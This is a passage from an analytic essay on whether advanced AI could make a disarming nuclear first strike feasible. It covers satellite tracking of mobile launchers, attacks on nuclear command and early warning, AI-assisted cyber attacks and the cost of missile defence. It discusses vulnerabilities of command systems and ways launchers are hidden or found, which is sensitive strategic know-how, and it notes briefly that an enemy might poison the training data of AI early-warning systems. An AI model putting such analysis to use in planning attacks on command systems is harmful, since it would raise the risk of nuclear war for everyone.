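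In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar constellations for tracking mobile launchers. The most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, plus a similar amount to operate for 20 years. This constellation could have imaged a given area at a resolution of one metre only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising this to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

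Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, and CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* describes how they were used to observe Russian forces during the war in Ukraine. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a satellite covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs would have. Covering the same area would take about a hundred of them, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost of covering a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite.

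Matching the 88-satellite design would take roughly 8,800 small satellites, costing $44–88 billion. If AI-run factories could build them for $250,000 each, about what a Starlink communications satellite costs, the total would fall to about $2.2 billion. Large constellations are coming even without cheaper satellites. The United States plans to launch its first satellites for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. Pimpale thinks continuous coverage of an entire country is already possible without any AI lead, and that China is working towards it too.

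### How far a launcher can drive

A sighting goes out of date on land just as it does at sea. The table is based on the assumption that the launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour after the satellite passes.

| Time since the last sighting | Where the figure comes from | Distance driven | Area if the launcher can go in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | SkySat's average of six visits a day | 120 km | 45,000 km² |
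| 48 minutes | Planet's goal of 30 visits a day | 24 km | 1,800 km² |
| 30 minutes | Pimpale's estimate for today's radar satellites | 15 km | 700 km² |
| 7 minutes | Average response time of the 21-satellite design | 3.5 km | 38 km² |

An attacker that sights a mobile launcher frequently may still miss it, because a long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. Even if the attacker knows the launcher's exact location when firing, the launcher can drive 10 to 20 kilometres before the warhead lands.

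The attacker could bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive off-road. Attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each, which is about twice as many as the United States has deployed.

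Alternatively, the attacker could send its missile new coordinates in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. One expert told Press that if enemy missiles accepted such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". Current warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. The attacker would therefore need new long-range missiles as well as better satellites. Superhuman AI could shorten their development, but the attacker would still have to test and build them.

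### Drones, ground sensors and radio signals

Lieber and Press modelled a search for North Korean launchers. According to Loss, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on up to 50 passes a day, or roughly one every half hour. Four drones outside North Korean airspace and four inside it could continuously watch about 97 percent of the roads.

The model calculates whether a sensor could observe a road, and assumes that analysts would then recognise any launcher on it. Ludvik adds that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and Russia about 140 times. Both also have modern air defences that could shoot down many of the drones, and detecting the first drone would warn either country that an attack might be coming.

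Ground sensors can detect engine noise, vibrations or radiation. An attacker could disguise them as rocks beside likely routes. Pimpale points out that if the defender found one, it would probably search the whole route and find the rest.

Radio signals may be a greater weakness. Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022) notes that Russian launchers must stay in contact with their commanders to receive a launch order. An adversary can locate a transmitter if several satellites pick up the same signal. Crews can reduce this risk by using landlines, very short radio bursts or decoy transmitters. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoys for every real transmitter, with AI generating convincing false messages.

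### From images to targets

Modern sensors produce far more images than human analysts can examine. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy calls the search for launchers a classic problem of finding patterns in a large dataset. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a rival has photographs for training an image classifier. If software could examine every image within seconds, it could greatly shrink the area an attacker must search and bombard. In 2017, the US military began using AI to analyse drone video in Iraq and Syria under Project Maven. It has also funded research on detecting preparations for missile launches.

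Launchers are hard to identify because they are very rare among the vehicles on the road. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that misidentified only 0.01 percent of other vehicles as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies around a million other vehicles per launcher. To produce only one false target for every ten launchers, the software could misidentify only one in ten million other vehicles.

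An attacker could avoid much of this problem by following each launcher from its garrison, so that the software would not have to pick it out of traffic. The software would then have to keep track of the launcher under bridges, in tunnels and among similar trucks. If it had a 99 percent chance of keeping track of each launcher each hour, it would lose about 11 out of 50 in a day, unless it could find them again.

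Current systems can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. The US Air Force tested a target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When tested on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. According to Loss, a program can also score well by almost never reporting a launcher, because training sets contain few launchers and many ordinary trucks.

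Much better AI would probably overcome many of these faults, which are those of image classifiers from the 2010s. It would have more trouble with a good disguise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Fetter and Sankaran judge that nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. An AI would have needed other evidence, such as where the lorry had come from or how its escorts behaved.

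The attacker also cannot rehearse against every countermeasure, because the defender can keep some secret until wartime. In 1991 the American Patriot missile-defence system failed against Scuds that broke up in flight and confused its software. Engineers needed 11 software changes to fix it. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would not have time to learn from a first failure.

### Tunnels, decoys and jamming

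Defenders have simple ways of hiding launchers. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could track China's DF-31 missiles continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Li also thought that the DF-31s might not survive a nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so large. On this account, neither China nor the United States could be fully confident of the outcome.

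Pimpale describes how a government could hide its mobile launchers by covering a few hundred miles of remote road within months. Metal mesh over the road blocks radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and opaque cloth on top blocks cameras. The attacker might respond with satellite lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, although nobody has yet built one sensitive enough to find a single truck. The defender could then seal and ventilate the covered road, or run its launchers on electricity.

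Each step makes the launchers less mobile and more expensive. Pimpale compares the end result with the shelters the United States planned for the MX missile and abandoned. The attacker would know where the tunnels were and could bombard them along their whole length, but many launchers would probably survive.

Decoys also require vehicles and crews, but they can burden the attacker more than the defender. If nine convincing decoys accompany each launcher, an attacker that cannot tell them apart needs ten times as many warheads. Jamming can blind a radar satellite, although the signal reveals the jammer's location. Mountains cast radar shadows, which satellites can partly overcome by looking from several angles.

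In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites, opening gaps in coverage during which its launchers could move. This would work better against 21 large satellites than against thousands of small ones, which the attacker could quickly replace.

Pimpale considers finding mobile launchers the most achievable part of a disarming strike, but Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable defender could counter persistent tracking. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Pimpale's case is strongest before the defender has dispersed its launchers or covered its roads. Fetter and Sankaran are more convincing about a large country that has done both, especially since the attacker would still lack a missile that could follow a moving target.

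Russia and China could protect themselves against a surprise attack by keeping some launchers on the road at all times. This would wear out vehicles and crews and increase the risk of accidents. It would also give a rival regular practice at tracking the launchers. Press notes that the United States learned to follow Soviet submarines through such practice.

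## Attacks on nuclear command and early warning

An attacker that cannot find every nuclear weapon might try to block the order to fire them. A half-hour delay might give its warheads enough time to destroy the silos, launcher garrisons and bomber bases. A delay matters much less for submarines at sea, because they can still fire hours later.

Nuclear command systems must meet two conflicting requirements. Weapons must always fire when a legitimate leader orders it, and they must never fire otherwise. Cortino and Murphy (2026) call this the "always/never" requirement in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Extra checks make a false launch less likely, but they also give an attacker more steps to disrupt.

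### From sensor to launch

The American system is the best documented. It has more than 250 components, and an order to retaliate against a missile attack depends on five steps.

| Step | Time it takes | What an attacker would have to disrupt | Main backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes after the enemy's launch | Infrared satellites and ground radars | Two kinds of sensor; explosion detectors on GPS satellites |
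| Assessment | Whatever the other steps leave | The data, or the centres that combine them | Comparison of independent sensors; alternate command centres |
| Decision | Up to 10 minutes | The president, or the president's links to commanders | Successors, airborne command posts, delegated authority |
| Authentication and transmission | About 1 minute | Every route by which the order could travel | Satellites, several kinds of radio, landlines, relay aircraft |
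| Execution | 2 minutes for silo missiles, 12–15 for submarines | Launch crews or their equipment | Launch of silo missiles by command from aircraft |

US satellites detect a rising missile by its hot exhaust, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain pick the missile up later in its flight. The satellites are few and expensive. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is now adding many smaller satellites in low orbits. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes the head of the Space Force asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. Blinding the sensors would itself warn the United States of an attack, and detectors on GPS satellites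 could still report the first nuclear explosions.

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an imagined Russian first strike through the later steps. Officers assess the data in a series of conference calls, which bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. They look for agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so an attacker trying to hide its missiles would have to deceive both.

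The president chooses from prepared options and proves their identity with codes on a card. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide, according to The Japan Times (2017). The main command centre is in the Pentagon, with alternates in mountain bunkers. Four E-4B aircraft can serve as flying command centres for the president or a successor. If the ground centres fail, a senior officer on another aircraft can direct nuclear operations under classified rules.

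Commanders send a launch order as a short encrypted message over many routes at once. Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater blocks most radio. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate only tens of metres, so a submarine must come fairly close to the surface to receive them. The transmitters on land are large and easy to find. As a backup, the US Navy has E-6B aircraft that trail long antennas, but Pimpale notes that the Navy stopped flying them around the clock in 1991. A surprise attack might catch them on the ground.

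Launch crews check the launch order against sealed codes, and at least two people must act together to fire. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), Blair said that commanders would carry out the order in "a minute or so", and that silo missiles would fire in two minutes and submarines in 15. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 12 minutes for submarines. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. If a submarine received no order, its crew would need some other authority to fire. British crews have letters of last resort, but Hays found no public evidence that American crews carry anything similar.

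Pimpale judges that all communications with submarines are vulnerable, while links to silos are difficult to cut, especially if a state lays many buried cables. This makes an attack harder, because the silo missiles that need their launch order within minutes have the sturdiest links, and the submarines with the weakest links can wait. Delaying the submarines would still help an attacker with good missile defences if the surviving submarines then fired a few at a time. According to the Nautilus Institute, Cold War planners in the US Air Force expected Soviet attacks on communications to make retaliation piecemeal in this way.

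### Launch on warning and its false alarms

Launch on warning protects silo missiles from even a very accurate attack, provided that the defender can finish all five steps in time.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Sending the order and firing the silo missiles takes about three minutes, so if the president takes ten to decide, 17 remain for detection and assessment. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes. With the same time for decision and launch, that would leave two minutes to detect the attack, rule out an error and reach the president. Pimpale estimates that some submarine missiles could arrive in under ten minutes, which would leave no time for those steps.

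Lieber and Press made a similar argument about Russia in 2006, estimating that its leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, could shorten the warning time further because they are harder to track. But moving many submarines close to an enemy's coast increases the risk that the enemy finds one and raises its alert level. These ways of weakening launch on warning depend little on AI. Pimpale considers them the most mature part of a disarming strike and the part that needs AI least.

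Governments deliberately leave it unclear whether they would launch on warning. A 1981 American directive said the country would not rely on firing missiles irrevocably on warning, but had to be ready to launch its bombers, which it could recall. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm actual nuclear explosions before retaliating. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information that a massive air and space attack has been launched and crossed its border. A Chinese military text describes firing after China has confirmed an enemy launch but before the warheads land. An attacker might guess that leaders would wait for a first explosion, but it could lose its cities if it were wrong.

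The danger of not waiting is a launch on a false alarm, and there have been several:

- In 1967 a solar flare disrupted American warning radars, and commanders at first suspected Soviet jamming.
- On 9 November 1979, screens at four command centres showed nearly 1,500 Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off. After six minutes, officers found that someone had loaded a training tape, according to The Royal Gazette.
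- In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false attack. During one of these two alarms (accounts differ about which), the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned that it was false.

The Pentagon responded with guidance that two independent sources, using different physical principles, should support any warning. This rule would probably have stopped the 1979 alarm early, because the radars had detected nothing. But applying it takes time. Spending six minutes to find an error leaves enough time when the missiles are 30 minutes away, but not when they are 15 minutes away and the president needs ten minutes.

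AI could help with early warning by comparing data from many sensors faster than people can. Hays suggests that well-designed systems could make warnings clearer, leaving more time for discussion. But an enemy might corrupt the data used to train such a system, and officers under pressure might trust a confident answer they cannot check. Hays therefore recommends prioritizing resilience over speed. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not limit the use of AI in the warnings that inform that decision.

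### Killing or isolating the leadership

American presidents have sole authority to order a nuclear launch. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call this a potential single point of failure, at least until a successor takes over. They imagine AI-guided drones making it easier to assassinate the president. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

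Pimpale thinks that a decapitation strike would delay retaliation but could not realistically prevent it, because the three largest nuclear powers all have backup arrangements. The length of the delay is largely guesswork. Pimpale's best estimate is about ten minutes, but elsewhere in the same essay the figure is more than 30. The difference matters because an attacker using missiles from another continent could destroy the silos in 30 minutes but perhaps not in ten.

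A strike on the capital could also work against the attacker by killing everyone with the authority to negotiate. A government that had lost most of its weapons but still had its cities might have chosen to do so. The decision would then pass to officers who had just seen their government destroyed.

A state that feared decapitation could share launch authority more widely. American presidents have done this, although the details remain secret. The United States also developed a rocket in the 1960s that could broadcast launch orders if other links failed, as Perimeter's rockets did for the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Salib expect that some states might go further and build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. They consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous. Each makes retaliation more certain by weakening the guarantee that weapons will never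 fire without a legitimate order.

### What AI could add to a cyber attack

Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but that AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Those systems rely on software to send messages and on cryptography to authenticate them.

Pimpale thinks AI research would help more directly with cyber attacks than with any other way to weaken launch on warning, because cyber attacks are almost entirely a problem of software and intelligence. Much of the software in nuclear command systems is old and almost certainly contains flaws. People already use AI to find flaws in other software and develop exploits for them.

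Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, confusing commanders and slowing their reactions. Even an attack that merely harassed parts of the system might look like an attempt to disable them, and the victim might blame the wrong country.

Flaws are easiest to find in software that an attacker can examine at length. The codes that authenticate launch orders are secret, and the system relies partly on sealed codes that people deliver by hand. A superhuman AI might analyse such a system very well, but it would first have to obtain the details. It might do so by helping spies, which Pimpale lists among the possible uses of such an AI.

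### Old systems and their replacements

Many nuclear command systems have no connection to the internet, which makes them harder to reach but not safe. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into a plant whose computers were also isolated. The systems' age also helps, because many components are analogue and lack the kinds of weakness found in modern software. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines.

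The United States is replacing much of this equipment. Cortino and Murphy write that new relay aircraft should arrive in the late 2020s and new flying command centres in the mid to late 2030s. They add that communications are moving to internet-like networks that may not have been proven under attack. Hays sees particular danger where old systems connect to new digital ones. Fetter and Sankaran cite American government findings that newer weapon systems also have serious cyber vulnerabilities, including the next missile submarine and the next silo missile. They think it plausible that Russian and Chinese weapons have similar ones.

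Modernisation could also make the backups less independent of one another. Suppose an order can travel by five routes and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each.

chance that the order arrives = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

If the attacker's chance of blocking each of the five routes rises from 90 to 99 percent, the order has only a 5 percent chance of arriving. But if all five routes use the same flawed software, one attack could block them all, and five routes would be no better than one. The order would then have only a 10 percent chance of arriving even if the attacker's chance of success were still 90 percent. A mix of telephone lines, radios and aircraft from different decades is inefficient, but its parts are unlikely to all share the same flaw.

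A superhuman AI could threaten even a varied system if it found a separate flaw in each part. People have rarely had the time or skill to find flaws in all of 250 components. If AI made this quick and easy, an attacker's main obstacles would be getting access to the systems and being confident that the attack would work.

### Why an attacker could not be confident

A military can test a missile on a range, but it cannot test a cyber attack on an enemy's real command system without risking discovery. It could build a copy of the system, but the copy's accuracy would depend on its intelligence, which could be out of date if an operator had changed a setting or replaced a computer the week before. The attacker might also wrongly believe that the attack had disabled a communications link.

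Past operations give some idea of what to expect. In 2007 Israel reportedly used cyber attacks and electronic warfare to blind Syrian air defences while its aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor, and it lost no aircraft. But Syria was a much weaker country, and the effect had to last for only one raid. On the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia disabled Viasat satellite modems, but Ukraine still managed to organise its defence. Fetter and Sankaran count more than 100 later cyber attacks on satellite systems in that war, none of them as sophisticated. They infer that such weapons may work only once, and best when nobody expects them.

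Partly disrupting nuclear command would not be enough for a disarming strike. In the earlier example of a state with 1,000 warheads, an average of 36 reached the attacker when the order to retaliate had a 90 percent chance of arriving. If a cyber attack cut that chance to 50 percent, the average would still be 20. To get the average below one by cyber attack alone, the attacker would have to cut the chance to less than 2.5 percent and keep it there until it had found the remaining weapons. Blocking the order would leave the missiles intact, and engineers would be working to restore the links.

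An attacker could be worse off if its intrusion into a command system were discovered than if it failed. The defender might fix the flaw, send its submarines to sea and disperse its mobile launchers, which would undo the advantages of surprise. It might also conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton, 2018) pointed out that the United States, in its 2018 nuclear policy, threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command and control. Even ordinary spying could look like preparation for a strike, because the first steps of both are much the same.

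Mistakes are especially likely because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Hays notes that the satellites meant to carry American nuclear orders spend most of their time on conventional communications. An enemy that attacked them to win a conventional war could appear to be starting a nuclear one. The Institute for Defense Analyses advises American planners to assume they will not immediately be able to identify the source of a cyber attack.

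Fetter and Sankaran conclude that cyber weapons are unlikely to add much to the temptation to start a nuclear war, although a state that had already decided to strike might use them to improve its chances. Pimpale is more optimistic about what AI could add, but still judges cyber attack to be the method whose success is hardest to guarantee. Both views fit the evidence. A cyber attack could usefully supplement a disarming strike, but it would be reckless for a government to rely on it as the main weapon.

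AI also helps defenders, who have some advantages that attackers lack. A government can give an AI the complete designs of its own command system and let it search the real equipment for flaws without risking war. Hays adds that AI could detect an attack on communications and reroute messages faster than human operators could, and notes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software that defends networks on its own. Repairing flaws may take longer than finding them, because nuclear systems must pass rigorous certification.

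A state whose AI was far behind its rival's would have more trouble defending its command and early-warning systems, since the rival might find flaws that the state's own tools missed. But some of its best protections would not depend on AI. It could bury more cables, keep a relay aircraft in the air, or give submarine commanders written orders in a safe, where no cyber attack could reach them.

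## Missile defence against a weakened retaliation

A disarming strike would probably miss a few weapons, and some of their crews would still receive an order to fire or already hold one. The attacker's last protection would be to shoot down any missiles those crews launched.

A long-range missile's flight has three phases, and defences work differently in each. The times below come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers.

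| Phase | Length | How interception works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the rocket motors are burning | 3–5 minutes | An interceptor homes in on the rocket and hits it before it releases its warheads | The interceptor has to start close by |
| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes | A small guided craft, called a kill vehicle, collides with each warhead | Light decoys follow the same path as the warheads |
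| Terminal: the warheads fall through the atmosphere | Under a minute | A short-range interceptor hits each warhead after the air has slowed the decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

The only system that now defends the continental United States against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, which hit warheads in midcourse. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead. Four fired at the same warhead would have a 96 percent chance if their failures were independent, but the 44 interceptors could then engage only 11 warheads. The failures may not be independent, as the American Physical Society panel points out. A design flaw or a good decoy could make all four miss.

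Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, two physicists who helped lead that panel, are sceptical of missile defence as a whole. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on it over about seven decades. Yet they write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that no American system has shown it can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

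### How many warheads get through

Suppose 50 warheads are on their way and the defence stops each one with a probability of 90 percent. On average, five get through. The chance that none does is much smaller than 90 percent, because the defence has to succeed 50 times in a row:

chance that no warhead gets through = (chance of stopping each one)^(number of warheads)

If a missile defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all 50 warheads in a retaliatory strike is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 50 rises to about 60 percent.

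| Warheads on their way | No leaks at 90% interception | No leaks at 99% | No leaks at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

If a first strike cuts the number of retaliating warheads to a tenth, a missile defence can let through ten times as large a share of them and about the same number will land. A defence that would be useless against an intact arsenal could therefore be valuable to a state that had just destroyed most of that arsenal.

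Several layers of defence could together achieve a very high interception rate even if no single layer is excellent. If three layers each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, only 0.8 percent get past all three, and the chance of stopping all 50 warheads in an attack is 67 percent. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If one kind of decoy defeats two of the layers, ten of the 50 warheads get through on average.

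Combat gives some idea of what a good defence can do against easier targets. The American Physical Society panel cites an estimate that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 percent of the medium-range missiles in a 2024 Iranian attack. Those missiles carried conventional warheads and flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental missile. If a defence stopped 80 percent of 50 nuclear warheads, ten would still land.

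### Why a ragged retaliation is easier to stop

Lamb and Grego see "no prospect" of a defence that could stop a full Russian attack for the foreseeable future, and Pimpale thinks such a defence is probably still implausible even with AI. Pimpale's argument is about defending against a few dozen missiles launched from submarines, mobile launchers and silos that survived a first strike.

Striking first would help the attacker's defence in other ways than by shrinking the retaliation. The victim would have lost many of the weapons it could have used against the attacker's satellites and radars. The attacker would also have chosen when to strike, so its crews would be ready, and its defences could fire at any missile that rose from the victim's territory or from the sea without spending seconds, as they must in peacetime, checking that the launch was not a test or a space mission.

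But even one missed submarine could launch a substantial attack. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that a Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. If the present American system fired four interceptors at each warhead, it would have none left for 89 of them. Destroying the missiles in the boost phase would be far more efficient, since one hit can stop six warheads and their decoys.

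### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of place

The boost phase, when a missile's motor is burning, is so short that an interceptor has to be within several hundred kilometres of the missile when it takes off. Ships and aircraft cannot get that close to launch sites deep inside Russia or China, or to a submarine that has not been located. This is the argument for space-based interceptors, armed satellites that would hit missiles during the boost phase.

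A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and cannot hover over one place. Most of the satellites are therefore on the wrong side of the world, or at least too far away, at any given moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, model how many satellites a defence would need. A simplified version of their calculation is:

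reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

satellites needed to keep one in reach = area they patrol ÷ (π × reach²)

Burn time is how long the missile's motors run. Release time is the delay before the interceptor sets off, while the defence detects the launch and decides to fire. The table assumes interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second, a release time of 30 seconds, and satellites that patrol the whole Earth.

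| Burn time | Example | Reach | Satellites to keep one in reach | Satellites for two shots at each of 16 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 seconds | North Korea's Hwasong-15 | 1,040 km | 150 | 4,800 |
| 190 seconds | Rough estimate for China's DF-31 | 640 km | 400 | 12,700 |
| 100 seconds | A possible fast-burning missile | 280 km | 2,100 | 66,000 |

These figures favour the defence by ignoring the time an interceptor needs to accelerate and descend from its orbit. However, they also assume that all 16 missiles take off together, which understates what the defence can do. A submarine fires its missiles one after another, so other satellites move into range between launches. In 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes. At that pace, a defence against missiles that burn for 190 seconds would need about a third as many satellites.

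Published estimates of how many interceptors a defence would need in orbit vary widely. Scoles reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculates that about 1,900 would keep an average of two within reach of any point on Earth. Two MIT physicists estimate in *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026) that it would take several thousand interceptors to guarantee at least two shots at a single missile, and ten times as many for a salvo of ten.

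### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, described a narrower first aim of stopping a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to link existing systems by 2028 and add new technologies, such as lasers, by 2035.

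The United States has no space-based interceptors in service. Twelve companies passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Space Force expects to pay these companies $3.2 billion in prizes before deciding whether to order a full constellation. Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce the interceptors unless they are "affordable and scalable", The Cipher Brief reports. The programme's first large tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

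Funding is also in doubt. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized funding it (Novelly, 2026). A month later the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve the additional $18 billion Trump had requested for it.

#### The $1.2 trillion estimate

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with about 60 percent of that going to the space-based interceptors.

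The CBO's design has 7,800 armed satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched together. With two shots at each missile, 20 satellites, or one in 390, have to be within reach at once. The satellites orbit so low that drag from the upper atmosphere brings them down within about five years. To keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years, the United States would have to build roughly 30,000, at an average of $22 million each, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The CBO stresses that Russia or China could overwhelm this system with the missiles they already have.

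Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, and objects that outside analysts do not understand the Pentagon's design. The Pentagon has kept most of it secret. David Mosher, who directs the CBO's work on national security, said in August that the Pentagon had refused the CBO's requests for briefings. The CBO therefore had to design its own system to meet the requirements of Trump's order. Guetlein may well be right that the Pentagon intends to build something else, but a much cheaper system would probably have far fewer interceptors in space and stop fewer missiles.

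A defence built against North Korea could also worry Russia and China. Lamb and Grego report that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles at once, slightly more than a single Russian submarine carries. A system that could stop that attack would have about the capacity needed to stop a weakened retaliation, even if its owner intended it only for North Korea.

### Whether AI could make interceptors cheap enough

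Pimpale argues that cost and production have limited missile defence more than physics has, and that AI could greatly ease both constraints. In Pimpale's estimate, reusable rockets could soon launch a one-tonne interceptor for $100,000. AI would do most of the design, software and electronics work, and mass production would lower the price of the interceptor itself to about $100,000. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, compared with the more than $800 billion the United States spends on defence each year.

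On numbers alone, 100,000 satellites would be enough to counter a submarine that the first strike missed in every row of the table above, even if its missiles burned for only 100 seconds. Pimpale more cautiously assumes that each additional missile in a salvo could require 10,000 more satellites. On that assumption, the constellation could engage ten missiles, fewer than one Russian submarine carries.

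Pimpale's price is harder to believe. Stein and colleagues assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch, which is 13 times Pimpale's figure, and they call this an unlikely best case. They base it on Brilliant Pebbles, an American design from the 1980s. The CBO's average of $22 million, which includes launch, is 110 times Pimpale's total.

Cheaper rockets alone would not close this gap. The CBO assumes a launch price of $500 a kilogram, while commercial customers now pay about $4,200 a kilogram for a dedicated flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9. At the assumed price, launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer, so most of the savings would have to come from the interceptors.

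SpaceX's Starlink satellites show that large savings are possible. The American Physical Society panel puts their cost at about $3 million a tonne, including launch, compared with $32–54 million in the older estimates it uses for interceptors. At Starlink's price, 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $300 billion. AI would have to cut that cost by another factor of 15 to reach Pimpale's figure. The panel adds that no Pentagon purchase has yet achieved such savings for a whole system and cheap commercial satellites are often less reliable.

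Pimpale acknowledges that building hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent standard depends on manufacturing skills that nobody has fully written down. The scenario assumes AI that automates most office work and programming but is not necessarily superhuman. A superhuman AI that could run factories and learn those skills would make the price more plausible. The state that owned the system would still have to replace about 20,000 satellites a year, nearly twice as many as Starlink now has in orbit.

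Ground-based interceptors could also become cheaper. Pimpale expects their price to fall from $70 million to about $3 million each, with each carrying many small kill vehicles. The price of the $21 million silos that hold them would fall less, because building them takes mostly manual labour and materials.

#### The cost-exchange ratio

A defence can be affordable and still lose a race against a rival that keeps adding missiles. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio:

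cost-exchange ratio = cost of stopping one more missile ÷ cost of building one more missile

If adding a missile costs less than defending against it, the state building missiles has the advantage. The American Physical Society panel estimates that a rival could add a missile for about $20 million and force the United States to spend about 1,000 times as much on additional space-based interceptors.

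If only one in ten of a country's missiles would survive a first strike, the country has to build ten missiles, for $200 million, to add one to its retaliation. The table applies this calculation to the CBO's and Pimpale's figures.

| Satellites per additional missile | Price of each, in orbit | Cost of stopping one more missile | Ratio if every missile survives | Ratio if one in ten survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
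| 780 (CBO) | $22 million (CBO) | $17 billion | 860 | 86 |
| 10,000 (Pimpale) | $200,000 (Pimpale) | $2 billion | 100 | 10 |
| 780 (CBO) | $200,000 (Pimpale) | $156 million | 8 | 0.8 |

At Pimpale's prices, the defence is therefore competitive only when it needs fairly few satellites for each missile and the first strike has already destroyed most of the victim's arsenal. The ratios leave out some costs on both sides. The attacker would have to replace its satellites every five years and buy more warheads to attack the new missiles. A new missile with its silo and warheads could cost the victim well over $20 million.

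The victim could also respond by putting more warheads on its existing missiles or making them harder to intercept, which may be much cheaper than building more missiles.

### Obstacles that cheap production leaves

#### Decoys

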